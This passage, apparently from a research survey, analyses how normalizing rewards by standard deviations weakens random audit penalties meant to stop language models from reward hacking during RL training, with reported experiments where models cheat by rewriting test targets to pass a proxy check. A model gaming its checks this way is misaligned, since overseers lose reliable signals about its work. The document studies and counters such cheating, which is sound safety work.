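Recent methods for language models store reward statistics for each prompt or for groups of similar prompts. This lengthens the lag in one respect, because a prompt's statistics can change only when that prompt comes up again.

*DCPO* standardizes rewards over all the answers the model has ever given to the same problem. It justifies this by treating a problem's rewards as draws from one distribution throughout training, citing evidence that this type of training mostly changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already produce. But changing those probabilities also changes the right scale. The distribution also shifted in DCPO's own runs, where early outputs often earned −1 for having the wrong format and the models quickly learned to avoid this. The old penalties stay in the statistics for problems drawn in those first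 steps.

DCPO limits the influence of old data by blending. Let A_new be the usual advantage within the current group and A_total the reward standardized with the cumulative statistics. The i-th time a problem comes up, DCPO computes two averages:

((i − 1)/i)A_new + (1/i)A_total

(1/i)A_new + ((i − 1)/i)A_total.

The method keeps whichever value is closer to zero. If all rewards in the group are equal, A_new is zero and the result is A_total/i, so the group still contributes to the update. This was the method's main purpose, and the share of outputs with a nonzero advantage rose from 44% under GRPO to 72%, averaged over four models. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the blended advantages alone improved math scores over GRPO. The rewards were −1, 0 or 1, so these results don't show how the method would handle spikes.

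DCPO trains on about 25,000 problems in batches of 512, with 16 answers each, so a problem comes up about every 49 steps. In the running example, suppose a problem has come up eight times and one of its 128 answers, on the second occasion, received a spike of −200. The cumulative standard deviation is then 17.6. In a typical current group, one answer is 1 point above average and another is 1 point below. GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, but DCPO gives +0.25 and −0.10, because the second average is closer to zero in both cases. A spike from nearly 300 steps ago has reduced the gap between their advantages to 17% of its size under GRPO, even if the policy has stopped failing on this problem.

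Choosing the smaller value also weakens new corrections. If the first spike arrives on the eighth occasion, its cumulative advantage is −11.3, but DCPO reduces it to −4.8. Because this choice depends on the rewards, DCPO's expected update can differ in direction from a fully audited one, in addition to any lag.

*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) pools the reward history of similar prompts and updates it only after the policy step. New data get a weight of 0.9, so the history consists mostly of the last batch in which such prompts appeared. The method mixes this history with the current group's statistics and gives the history less weight when its rewards are noisy. A reward spike from an audit would make the history noisy, so the method would give more weight to the current group's standard deviation, which would bring back the bias of whitening.

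Chang and colleagues found that using history indiscriminately can hurt performance. Mixing history and group statistics equally gave an average math score of 43.7, below GRPO's 45.5, while the adaptive mix reached 51.7. Because the memory is short, the poor result may come from pooling different prompts rather than from old data. Chang and colleagues expect that the method may do worse when the data distribution shifts substantially.

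Another option is to discount old results more heavily the more the policy has changed. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) tracks the average reward of each prompt and multiplies the weight of old results by 2^(−D/H) at each update. Here D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt, and H is a constant that the trainer chooses. On five math benchmarks, the method scored 63.8 with majority voting over 32 answers, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

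Xu and Ding subtract the average computed before the current update, which keeps the gradient unbiased, but they then divide by the batch's standard deviation. With audit spikes, that division would bias the update again. Applying their forgetting rule to the scale instead would discard old spikes soon after the policy changes, but at a failure rate of 0.01 the next spike would still take 20 batches on average to arrive.

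## Experiments on dividing by a standard deviation that includes the spike

The case against dividing audit-scaled rewards by a standard deviation is mostly arithmetic, and few experiments test it in training. In the clearest one, Li and colleagues trained a model on their arithmetic puzzles with and without the division, using the same scaled audits. At the end of training, the model still cheated on 19.06% of outputs when they divided by each group's standard deviation, compared with 0.82% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run.

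The puzzles come from the Countdown-Code task. The model writes a test file and a solution file, which contains an arithmetic expression and its target value. The proxy check only runs the test, so the model can pass by rewriting the target. The proxy reward is 1.2 for passing the test, 0.2 for well-formed output that fails it and 0 for malformed output. An audit compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

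Under a full audit, a cheat earns −0.8, which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. Dividing the correction of −2 by the audit rate of 0.28 lowers the reward for a caught cheat to −5.94.

### A group with four cheats

The group of four cheats and four honest failures from the earlier calculation shows why the correction is so weak under division. If an audit catches one cheat, the group's mean reward is −0.19 and its standard deviation is 2.38. After normalization, the caught cheat gets −2.42, each of the three uncaught cheats gets +0.59 and each honest failure gets +0.17. With N − 1 in the variance, the cap for this group is 2.47, so the caught cheat's value is almost at the cap in magnitude even at this fairly high audit rate.

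The uncaught cheats still have the highest advantages in the group. The catch has only reduced their advantage from the +0.94 they get when audits catch nothing. The total push on cheating is then −0.08.

The same calculation works for any number of caught cheats. The last column shows the push when the trainer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Cheats caught | Probability | Push on cheating, with division | Push on cheating, without division |
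| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | +0.47 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.21 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.33 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.47 | −1.54 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.25 |

Without division, each catch lowers the push by 0.45. With division, the first catch lowers it by 0.55, but each later one lowers it by only about 0.13. Groups with two or more catches therefore lower the average push too little to offset the 27% of groups in which cheating goes unpunished, and the average is near zero.

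Scaled audits still have some use under division. If the trainer spent the same budget by auditing the whole group with probability 0.28 and giving caught cheats −0.8, the average push would be +0.206, which is worse. One training run that audited randomly chosen whole groups and used that fixed penalty ended with 50.12% cheating.

### Training with and without the division

All runs started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after 32 steps of training without audits, when the model cheated in about a quarter of its outputs. Each run then trained for 40 more steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt. The table gives averages over the last ten steps for the first random seed.

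| Audit scheme | Division by group standard deviation | Cheating | Correct | Total audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled, correction −2 | Yes | 19.06% | 42.54% | 1,832 |
| Scaled, correction −2 | No | 0.82% | 38.71% | 1,341 |
| Scaled, correction −1 | No | 14.73% | 36.56% | 1,660 |
| Low-pass, fixed penalty | Yes | 0.08% | 43.24% | 1,403 |
| Low-pass, fixed penalty | No | 0.00% | 54.30% | 1,559 |

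*Low-pass auditing* is the biased but less noisy scheme mentioned earlier, with a fixed reward of −0.8 for a caught cheat. It starts with the groups in which the fewest outputs passed the cheap check and stops when the budget runs out.

Removing the division also changes how much weight easy and hard prompts get, so the first two rows differ in more than the bias of the correction. But low-pass auditing suppressed cheating with or without the division, which suggests that the division allows cheating to persist only when combined with the large scaled rewards.

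The third row shows roughly how much the division weakens the correction. In that run, a full audit would have treated a cheat like an ordinary failure, which halves the correction to −1. Cheating averaged 19.4% over the whole run, close to the 20.0% with the full correction and division. In the group of four cheats and four failures, the expected push is also similar for the two versions, at exactly zero with the halved correction and close to zero with the full correction and division. This agreement is encouraging, but there was only one run of each version, and real groups also contain correct answers.

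The scaled run with division did, however, produce more correct answers during training than the one without it (42.54% against 38.71%). Without division, the policy stopped cheating, but about 60% of its outputs were neither correct nor cheats. With low-pass auditing, by contrast, removing the division raised correctness by 11 points.

One plausible explanation is that the cap on normalized rewards limits noise as well as the correction. Low-pass auditing has no huge rewards to cap, so removing the division does not hurt it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the comparison for scaled audits used only one seed.

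### The cost of the noise

Removing the division makes the expected gradient correct, but each spike then enters the gradient at full size. In the group above, the push without division averages −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.40. At an audit rate of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 2.5, ten times the size of the average.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out puzzles, with eight answers to each. Low-pass auditing and scaled audits without division differed by 6.1 to 11.8 points, with an average of 8.4 (p = 0.04 across seeds).

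They ruled out several simpler explanations, including cut-off answers. With scaled audits, 3.3 to 13.9% of answers were cut off at the length limit, compared with 0.2 to 1.6% with low-pass auditing. But when they doubled the limit and let the model finish all 1,779 of these answers, only nine became correct, and the gap hardly changed.

Only low-pass auditing used the division in this comparison, but that does not seem to have given it an advantage over scaled audits. Low-pass auditing did even better without the division, beating scaled audits by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds that Li and colleagues evaluated on held-out puzzles.

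Full auditing has the same expected gradient as scaled audits but avoided most of this loss, so noise is still the most likely cause. Turning off the division to remove the bias will probably reduce accuracy unless something else lowers the variance.

### Heavy penalties in the coding task

Li and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, always dividing by the standard deviation of each group of 16. These runs used fixed penalties instead of scaled ones, but some were large enough to dominate a group as a spike does.

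One comparison used an audit rate of 0.4 and a reward of −11.5 for a caught cheat and 3.5 for an uncaught one. One version audited each passing output independently, and the other audited whole groups at random. With a linear update, the two would have the same expected gradient. In training, independent audits led to 29 points less cheating than group audits on average over the 40 steps, in both seeds.

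Whole-group audits failed to suppress cheating in either seed. Independent audits suppressed it in one seed, but in the other cheating climbed back to 13.7%. These results match the direction of the earlier calculation for a group with eight cheats, in which only independent audits pushed against cheating.

Dividing by the standard deviation helped here because a large penalty raises it, which shrinks the other advantages in the group, including those of uncaught cheats. Independent audits spread the penalties over more groups than whole-group audits did, and so weakened the reinforcement of cheating in more of them. With a penalty of 0, whole-group audits did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

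Another run suggests that the size of a penalty matters little after division. Low-pass auditing suppressed cheating when a caught cheat received −0.25 instead of −2.5. If all the passing outputs in a group are cheats and the trainer audits all of them, the normalized rewards are nearly identical for any penalty below 0.5, the reward for an ordinary failure in this task. Without division, halving the correction in Countdown-Code raised late cheating from 0.82% to 14.73%.

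### One shifted reward in a saved group

Li, Tian and colleagues measured how much of the ordinary signal remains after a spike, which the training runs don't show. They used 5,000 saved groups of 16 math answers scored by a learned reward model. They shifted one reward at a time up or down by 0.5 to 16 standard deviations and recalculated the advantages without retraining.

These shifts are measured in units of the standard deviation of all saved rewards, which was 1.165. Rewards within a group varied much less, with a typical standard deviation of 0.165. A shift of four overall standard deviations is about 28 times the typical spread within a group, and a shift of 16 is about 113 times that spread.

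They measured how much the shift inflated the group's standard deviation and how much of the contrast among the 15 unchanged answers remained. The paper reports results for shifts of 4 and 16. The table's values for the other shifts come from the formula for one spike's effect on the variance, which reproduces both reported results. The third column gives the audit rate at which a correction of −2 would produce the same shift if the spread within a group were 1.

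| Shift, in overall standard deviations | Shift, in typical group standard deviations | Equivalent audit rate | Inflation of standard deviation | Contrast kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 57% | 1.3 times (calculated) | 76% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 28% | 2.0 times (calculated) | 50% |
| 2 | 14 | 14% | 3.6 times (calculated) | 28% |
| 4 | 28 | 7% | 6.9 times (measured) | 14.5% |
| 8 | 57 | 3.5% | 13.7 times (calculated) | 7% |
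| 16 | 113 | 1.8% | 27.4 times (measured) | 3.6% |

At an audit rate of 1%, a spike would be larger than any shift in this test, and a group of 16 would keep about 2% of its contrast. The formula is exact for any single group, so its fit here was expected. The test's new information is how narrow the spread within a real group can be, which means a reward that looks only moderately unusual among all rewards can still dominate its own group's standard deviation.

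The test also shows that the divisor, not the subtracted mean, causes the loss of contrast. The researchers replaced the mean with an estimate that resists outliers. The largest shift moved this estimate by only 0.06 overall standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the mean, but the group still kept only 3.5% of its contrast. It kept much more only when they also limited how far a single reward could lie from the center.

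### Standard deviations that are too small

In batches without a spike, the division can instead magnify small differences in reward, because the standard deviation is tiny when nearly all outputs earn the same reward.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when training 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems, with 1,024 outputs per batch. On easy problems, the models soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply. Removing the division made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied, and removing the division made little difference.

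Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found a similar effect when whitening advantages across whole batches. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that it would approach a perfect score. As it did, the whitened advantages grew even though the original ones were shrinking. Training without whitening reached a similar reward and did better on a held-out math competition. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, where the model was still improving, the gain was modest.

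Other experiments with ordinary rewards found smaller effects or none. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared normalizing over minibatches, normalizing over groups and not normalizing, and found no significant difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when a noisy reward model scored the outputs but mattered little when rewards were sparse and free of noise. These results don't cover rewards with spikes, so a lack of harm in ordinary training doesn't show that the division is safe to keep when adding audits.

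Spikes and tiny standard deviations can worsen each other's effects. Suppose the proxy reward in the running example is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, and the policy has learned to get 99% of its outputs accepted. The standard deviation is then about 0.1 in a batch without a spike and 8.8 in a batch with one. Whitening turns the difference between an accepted and a rejected output into about 10 in the first batch and 0.11 in the second.

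If a tenth of all outputs would still fail an audit, the effective correction shrinks to about −0.03, from −0.31 when the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Whitening amplifies the proxy signal only in batches where audits found no failures. A policy that has nearly mastered the proxy check is therefore especially hard to correct with whitened audit rewards.

### What remains untested

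No published experiment appears to have trained a model on audit-scaled rewards with whole-batch whitening or running normalization. The Countdown-Code runs come closest, but they normalized rewards within groups of eight, and their audit rate was 28 times that of the running example.

Despite their different sizes, a Countdown-Code group and a batch in the running example contain similar numbers of spikes on average. The group contained 0.57 caught cheats at the start of training, and the batch contains 0.51 spikes. In both, the divisor jumps severalfold when an audit catches something. The training result therefore supports the prediction that whitening a batch of 512 at an audit rate of 1% would seriously weaken the correction.

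Whitening over the whole batch instead of each group might have been enough in Countdown-Code, although it would not be enough when audits are rare. Each step had 256 outputs, and at first about 18 of them were caught cheats. By the reasoning used for the running example, dividing by the standard deviation of all 256 rewards would have kept about 98% of the correction's intended weight at first, and roughly 80% once cheating had fallen to 1% of outputs.

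Evidence on other parts of the problem is also indirect. Gupta checked the reversals of the expected update by adding up every possible outcome in 540 configurations, without training a language model. Li and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and trained them for only 40 steps after cheating had emerged, so we can learn little from their runs about a running scale that becomes outdated over thousands of batches. Their audits also used few resources and were reliable, and audits that use more resources or make mistakes may behave differently.

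Filling part of this gap would take little compute and no training. A trainer with saved outputs and full audit results could measure the bias by simulating thousands of random audit choices on the same batches, applying each normalizer, and comparing the average normalized rewards with those of a full audit. Measuring the effect of noise and stale statistics would require full training runs, ideally with several seeds and an audit rate near 1%.

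## Normalizers that handle the spike differently

Most replacements for the standard deviation come from robust statistics, which treats an extreme value as a probable error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and limits its influence. But an audit spike has to be large for the average reward to be correct, so a normalizer that shrinks spikes relative to other rewards removes part of the correction.

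The running example lets us compare the alternatives by the ordinary contrast each keeps, its effective correction (ideally −2) and the variance of its normalized rewards. That variance is 1.36 with full auditing and 41 with audit-scaled rewards. Rescaling cannot reduce it to 1.36 while keeping the correction, because each catch has to subtract 200 points for the correction to average −2.

### Medians and percentile ranges

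The *median absolute deviation* is the median distance of the rewards from their own median. For normally distributed rewards, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. One spike in a batch of 512 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 8.9 but raises this scaled deviation only to about 1.002, because a median doesn't depend on how large the largest distance is.

A percentile range works similarly. DreamerV3, a 2023 method that trains agents inside a learned model of their environment, divides by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. For normally distributed rewards, this distance is 3.29 standard deviations, and one spike in 512 rewards increases it by about 0.5%.

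Both scales keep over 99% of the ordinary contrast and an effective correction of −1.99 or better. But the spike enters the gradient at practically its full −200, so the variance is the same as with no normalization.

Percentile ranges stop working when spikes make up about 5% of the outputs. In the running example, this would take an audit rate of 50%, but a lower rate is enough if failures are more common. Suppose half of all outputs would fail and the trainer audits a tenth of them. A batch of 512 then contains about 26 spikes of −20, so the 5th percentile falls on a spike in some batches and on an ordinary reward in others, and the range jumps between about 5 and about 20. The plain standard deviation would be about 4.5 and vary by only a tenth, so it is the steadier choice when spikes are this common. The median deviation rises by only about 6% at this share of spikes and breaks down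 completely only when they make up half the batch.

Small groups are a problem for percentiles too. In a group of eight, a single spike is 12.5% of the samples, so with the usual interpolation the 5th percentile is about −130.

When most rewards are tied, the median deviation and the percentile range can both be zero. This happens if 99% of outputs earn a proxy reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, or if the code computes the scales over tokens and only the last of 50 tokens has a reward. DreamerV3 handles this by dividing by the range only when it is greater than 1. This rule also prevents a tiny standard deviation from magnifying small differences.

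Sullivan, Huang and colleagues tested percentile scaling and several other DreamerV3 techniques in PPO in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). They used 57 Atari games with three seeds each and 35 simulated control tasks with five seeds each. Percentile scaling on its own slightly improved Atari scores when rewards were unclipped and slightly lowered them when rewards were clipped to between -1 and 1. All the techniques together recovered most of the performance that PPO loses without clipping, but they didn't outperform clipping.

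Most of the gain came from a different technique, symlog, which trains the value model to predict sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1) instead of x. This turns a target of −200 into −5.3. With audits, the value model would predict an average of about −0.005 instead of −0.2, so audits would barely affect its predictions. This doesn't change the policy's expected gradient when each output has one reward, because the prediction serves only as a baseline.

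A robust scale helps with audits only if it replaces the whitening of advantages. Sullivan and colleagues, however, found that percentile scaling worked best when combined with PPO's usual whitening. If the whitening comes last, it cancels the percentile scale, since whitening removes any common divisor. If it comes first, the spike has already inflated the standard deviation. In either order, the effective correction in the running example is back at −0.31.

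They also had to slow the moving average that smooths the percentiles. DreamerV3 keeps 99% of the old value at each update, but at that rate the returns on some control tasks drifted down to zero, so they kept 99.5% there and 99.9% on Atari.

### Bounded maps and ranks

Robust scales leave the spike at full size. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that no shared divisor can both limit the spike and keep the contrast among the other rewards. Suppose that every normalized reward is (R − m)/d, where the center m stays bounded as one reward grows without limit. If d also stays bounded, the normalized outlier grows without limit. If the normalized outlier stays bounded, d must grow at least in proportion to the raw outlier, and all the other normalized rewards shrink to zero. The proof doesn't depend on how d is computed, so it covers every scale that all outputs share.

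Their answer is to bend large rewards before dividing. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, first computes a robust center for the group. It then replaces each distance u from that center by

χ(u) = u/√(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ. The error for a distance u is at most |u|³/(2κ²). Finally, the method divides by the root mean square of the bent distances, so one extreme reward can inflate the divisor only to a limited extent.

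This design is sensible if the outlier is a reward model error, which is the case it was intended for. For audits, the results depend on κ as follows.

| Limit κ | Spike after bending | Contrast kept in a batch with one spike | Effective correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −3.0 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 20 | −19.9 | 75% | −0.16 |
| 200 | −141 | 16% | −0.30 |
| None | −200 | 11% | −0.31 |

No value of κ does well in both columns. A low limit preserves the contrast but removes about 98% of the correction, which is ten times worse than plain whitening. With a high limit, the spike enters the divisor and the method turns into plain whitening.

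Using ranks gives a similar result without a parameter to choose. TACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, sorts the N rewards in a group and replaces the reward of rank r with the (r − ½)/N quantile of the standard normal distribution. Tied rewards share the average of their values. An outlier can reach at most 1.53 in magnitude in a group of 8, 2.89 in a group of 256 and 3.10 in a group of 512, all well below the caps under whitening. A caught failure moves every other output by at most one rank, so the contrast among those outputs is intact. But in a group of 512 the failure itself gets −3.10 whether the spike was −20 or −2,000. The effective correction for the failure is then about −0.03 at an audit rate of 1% and about −0.003 at 0.1%.

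*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method between ranks and raw rewards. It sorts the rewards for a prompt and measures the gap between each neighboring pair in units of the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that reward over the whole batch. It compresses each gap with a logarithm and spaces the outputs on a probability scale in proportion to the compressed gaps. Finally, it converts these positions to normal values, as in TACE.

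The logarithm may not compress an audit spike enough. In a typical group of eight from the running example, the gap below the ordinary rewards is about 150 interquartile ranges, and its logarithm is still about three times the sum of all the other compressed gaps. If the compression constant is 1 and the positions run from 1/16 to 15/16, the caught failure gets −1.53 and the other seven get between about +0.6 and +1.5. Those seven keep about a third of their usual spread, which is far more than the 1.5% they keep under whitening but less than they keep with plain ranks.

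Bai and colleagues used the method to train Meituan's large language model LongCat-Flash on a mixture of writing, instruction-following, math and coding tasks. One of their measures of success was how small a share of a group's total advantage belonged to the member with the largest advantage. A small share is reasonable when the rewards come from a grader, but an unbiased audit correction requires a large one, because at an audit rate of 1% a caught failure has to outweigh everything else in its group.

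### Normalizing each reward separately

Another approach is to normalize the proxy rewards and the audit corrections separately, so that a spike cannot enter the proxy's divisor. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate normalization for models that train on several rewards at once, such as correctness and format. Standard GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then whitens the total over the whole batch.

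The motivating example for GDPO is a group of two outputs scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one output earns nothing, GRPO assigns the two outputs advantages of ±0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO assigns ±0.71 if the other earns one and ±1.41 if it earns both. GDPO outperformed GRPO throughout the paper's experiments on tool use, math and coding, by up to 6.3% on a math competition.

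For audits, the two streams would be the proxy reward W and the correction, which is −200 for a caught failure and zero for every other output. The proxy stream then keeps its full contrast in every batch. But the correction stream has a long-run standard deviation of 6.3, and dividing by it shrinks the average correction over all outputs from −0.2 to about −0.03. The effective correction for a failing output is −0.32.

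Using the standard deviation of a single batch of 512 weakens the correction further. A lone spike becomes −22.6 whatever its original size, and the effective correction is about −0.20, compared with −0.31 when the summed rewards are whitened over the batch. Separate normalization leaves the expected penalty for a failure about the same but restores the proxy signal that works against it, so the balance moves further toward the proxy. Normalizing within groups of eight, as GDPO does by default, caps a caught failure at −2.65, so the average penalty for a failing output is about −0.03.

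GDPO allows a weight on each normalized reward, and in the running example a weight of about 10 on the correction stream restores the balance. The right weight depends only moderately on the failure rate, ranging from about 9 if 1% of outputs would fail to 15 if half would. It depends much more on the audit rate and is about 90 at an audit rate of 0.1%.

The last step of GDPO, which whitens the total over the batch, undoes this remedy. With a weight of 10, the spike is large again by that step, and the effective correction shrinks back to −0.31. Without extra weight, the step shrinks the correction from −0.20 to −0.16. Leaving the step out may not be safe, because Liu and colleagues report that training without it occasionally failed to converge. Replacing it with a lagged scale would steady the size of the updates without the bias.

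They also warn that weights may not work as intended when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because the model tends to maximize the easy one regardless of the weights. Their solution is to count the easy reward only for outputs that also do well on the hard one. The routine check is usually the easy reward here, but making it conditional on the audit would require auditing every output.

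### The scale of the fully audited reward

The audit-scaled reward has a standard deviation of 6.4, mostly because audits are chosen at random. The trainer can use the same partial audits to estimate the standard deviation under full auditing, which is 1.17.

The ordinary calculation squares the weighted rewards, so a caught failure adds (D/p)² = 40,000 to the sum of squares. Weighting the squares instead gives an unbiased estimate of the mean square under full auditing:

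M = (1/N) Σ [Wᵢ² + mᵢ(Yᵢ² − Wᵢ²)/p].

This is the audit-scaled reward with W and Y replaced by their squares, so it is unbiased by the same argument. A caught failure with a proxy reward of 0 now adds 4/0.01 = 400. In a batch with one such failure, M is about 1.78. The mean reward is −0.39, and subtracting its square from M leaves a variance of 1.63 and a scale of about 1.3, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary standard deviation.

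The spike becomes −157, and the batch keeps 78% of its contrast. The average over all batches is about 91%. Some bias remains because the scale still rises when an audit catches a failure, but the effective correction is about −1.7 if the caught failures have average proxy rewards.

The estimate can turn negative, because correcting the reward of an output that fails may make its square smaller. For example, a proxy reward of 2.5 becomes 0.5 after correction, so the square drops from 6.25 to 0.25. Multiplied by 100 and averaged over 512 outputs, this drop subtracts 1.17 from M, which was about 1. In the running example, the variance estimate is negative whenever the only caught failure has a proxy reward above about 2.1, as 2% of failures do. If failing outputs score 1 point above average on the proxy, as they might well do when they exploit it, the share is about 14%. The code therefore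 needs a floor, such as half the standard deviation of the proxy rewards.

Averaging M and the mean reward over earlier batches makes the floor less important and, if the current batch is left out, removes the bias. The variance estimate reaches a 10% error after about 34 batches, compared with 195 when it is computed from the audit-scaled reward. Because the target doesn't depend on p, the scale remains correct when the trainer changes the audit rate.

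### Adding the correction after normalization

The simplest way to keep audits out of the divisor is to normalize the proxy rewards alone and then add the correction in the same units:

Aᵢ = (Wᵢ − W̄)/s + mᵢ(Yᵢ − Wᵢ)/(ps),

where W̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the proxy rewards in the batch. Audits have no effect on s, so with the outputs held fixed, the average of Aᵢ over the random choice of audits is exactly (Yᵢ − W̄)/s. The contrast is complete and the effective correction is −2 at every audit rate. The scale can come from the same batch without causing the bias that batch whitening causes.

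| Method, batches of 512 at p = 0.01 | Average contrast kept | Effective correction | Typical value of a caught failure | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch whitening | 64% | −0.31 | −22.5 | 1 |
| Median deviation | almost 100% | −2.0 | −200 | 41 |
| Bounded map, κ = 3 | almost 100% | −0.03 | −3.4 | 1 |
| Ranks | almost 100% | −0.03 | −3.1 | 1 |
| Separate streams, without last step | 100% | −0.20 | −22.6 | 1.4 |
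| Separate streams, with last step | 88% | −0.16 | −16 | 1 |
| Scale of the fully audited reward | 91% | −1.7 | −157 | 24 |
| Correction after normalization | 100% | −2 | −200 | 41 |

The methods that keep the effective correction near −2 all have a variance of 24 or more, and the others lose at least 84% of the correction. The variance of 41 comes from auditing only one output in a hundred. To reduce the noise, a trainer has to audit more outputs, choose better which ones to audit, or accept some bias.

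Li and colleagues analyze a version of this method for whole groups, which they credit to a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*. The trainer audits a group with probability q, and an audit covers every output in it that passed the cheap check. Let A be an output's normalized advantage with proxy rewards and A* its normalized advantage with fully audited rewards. An unaudited group keeps A, and an audited group receives

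A + (A* − A)/q.

The average over audits is exactly A*. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not bias this average, because the division is part of computing A and A*, which are both fixed once the policy has produced the outputs. The variance is (A* − A)²(1 − q)/q. The target differs slightly from that of the per-output formula because the average update equals that of a full audit with its own standard deviation, so the trainer needs the audit results for the whole group.

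In the group of four cheats and four honest failures discussed earlier, A is +0.94 for each cheat and A* is −0.94. At the group's audit rate of 0.28, a cheat gets +0.94 if the group is not audited and −5.75 if it is, which gives an average of −0.94 and a standard deviation of 3.0. At a rate of 0.01, an audited cheat would get about −186, and the standard deviation would be 18.6.

Both versions fail if the training code normalizes the corrected advantages again. That division would depend on which audits took place, and in the running example it would bring the per-output version back to an effective correction of −0.31. Li and colleagues therefore switched off their trainer's own normalization. This step is easy to overlook because many libraries divide by a standard deviation by default, and doing so raises no error. The trainer can still subtract the group's mean, because the corrected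 advantages already sum to zero.

In the coding task, the group version with an audit probability of 0.33 per group brought late cheating below the 2% threshold in two of three seeds and to 3.44% in the third. In one run at an audit rate of 0.1, cheating ended at 0.82%. Plain low-pass auditing at the same rate ended with 40 to 45% cheating, so the reduction came from the larger corrections. In the arithmetic puzzles, the group version brought cheating down to between 0.35 and 2.19%, but accuracy fell about as much as it did with scaled audits without division.

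In another run, at an audit rate of 0.1, they multiplied the change that low-pass audits made to the normalized advantages by a fixed factor of 3.1, which they had calculated from saved outputs. Late cheating fell to 0.04%, with a third as many audits as they had used at a rate of 0.33. The update is biased, but its corrections are only 3.1 times the ordinary size, whereas scaling by the inverse of the audit rate would make them ten times the ordinary size. The result rests on one seed.

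The paper also describes a correction that leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether normalization comes before or after it. Let a be the reward for passing the cheap check and μ the mean reward of all outputs in the group that aren't cheats. If every cheat gets 2μ − a, its reward ends up as far below μ as it used to be above. The group's standard deviation stays the same, each cheat's advantage changes sign, and the differences between the other outputs are unaffected. This requires auditing every passing output in the group, and the penalty is a design choice rather than the result of the audit. The correction also doesn't account for unaudited groups, so an unbiased method would still have to add the change divided by q afterwards.

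### A separate term in the gradient

Moya and colleagues keep audit results out of the rewards, so the spike cannot shrink the proxy signal during normalization. Let g be the ordinary gradient from the proxy rewards and h their audit-based estimate of the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of h that points along g and then subtracts λ times the remainder from g, where λ is a constant the trainer chooses.

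Removing the part along g protects correct outputs. Because the remaining correction is perpendicular to g, it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises, at least for a very small step. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so if the cheap check never rejects a correct output, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs. In a small decision problem with a neural network policy, correct outputs became more likely throughout when the part along g was removed, but their probability at first fell along with that of errors when it was kept.

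The correction makes errors rarer only if λ times the squared length of the projected gradient is greater than the proxy's push toward them. Whitening the proxy rewards changes the length of g, which shifts this balance, so λ may need adjusting as the spread of the proxy rewards changes. But unlike with batch whitening, the balance doesn't jump when an audit catches a failure.

The noise is the same as with audit-scaled rewards. Moya and colleagues warn that a single batch's correction may fail to oppose errors. The projection also depends on an estimate of g, which became more accurate with larger batches in their tests.

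The method may be fragile in larger models. When Li and colleagues applied the original rule to all the parameters of their 3-billion-parameter model, the policy collapsed within one step. They switched to a version that measures angles after the Adam optimizer's rescaling. The original guarantees don't apply to this version.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The Hájek estimator also normalizes, by dividing by the sum of the inverse-probability weights, but it does not remove the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards doubles its result, whereas dividing by a standard deviation would cancel the change.

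The Hájek estimate corrects for the number of audits that took place. The trainer in the running example expects about five audits per batch, but may get two or ten. If exactly one of them finds a failure, the ordinary estimate of the average correction is −0.39 regardless of the number of audits. With a uniform audit rate, the Hájek estimate is the average correction among the audited outputs, which is −1 with two audits, −0.4 with five and −0.2 with ten. In Khan and Ugander's toy example, the Hájek estimate is exactly 1, the true mean, whether or not the very unlikely unit is sampled.

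Their large-sample variance formula gives the size of the improvement. With a uniform audit rate p, the variance per output is (1 − p)/p times the mean square of the correction for the ordinary estimator, and the same factor times the variance of the correction for the Hájek estimator. In the running example these are 39.6 and 35.6, a reduction of 10%. In general, the percentage reduction equals the failure rate, so it is large only when failures are common.

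Khan and Ugander study estimators that divide by (1 − λ) times the number of units plus λ times the sum of the weights. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the previous method.) With a uniform audit rate, the best choice is λ = 1, which gives the Hájek estimator. If the trainer audits suspicious outputs more often, the best λ is smaller. With the warning flag from the first part of the running example, the best λ is about 0.47. The variance is then 24.0, compared with 25.2 for the ordinary estimator and 25.6 for Hájek, a gain that hardly justifies the extra work.

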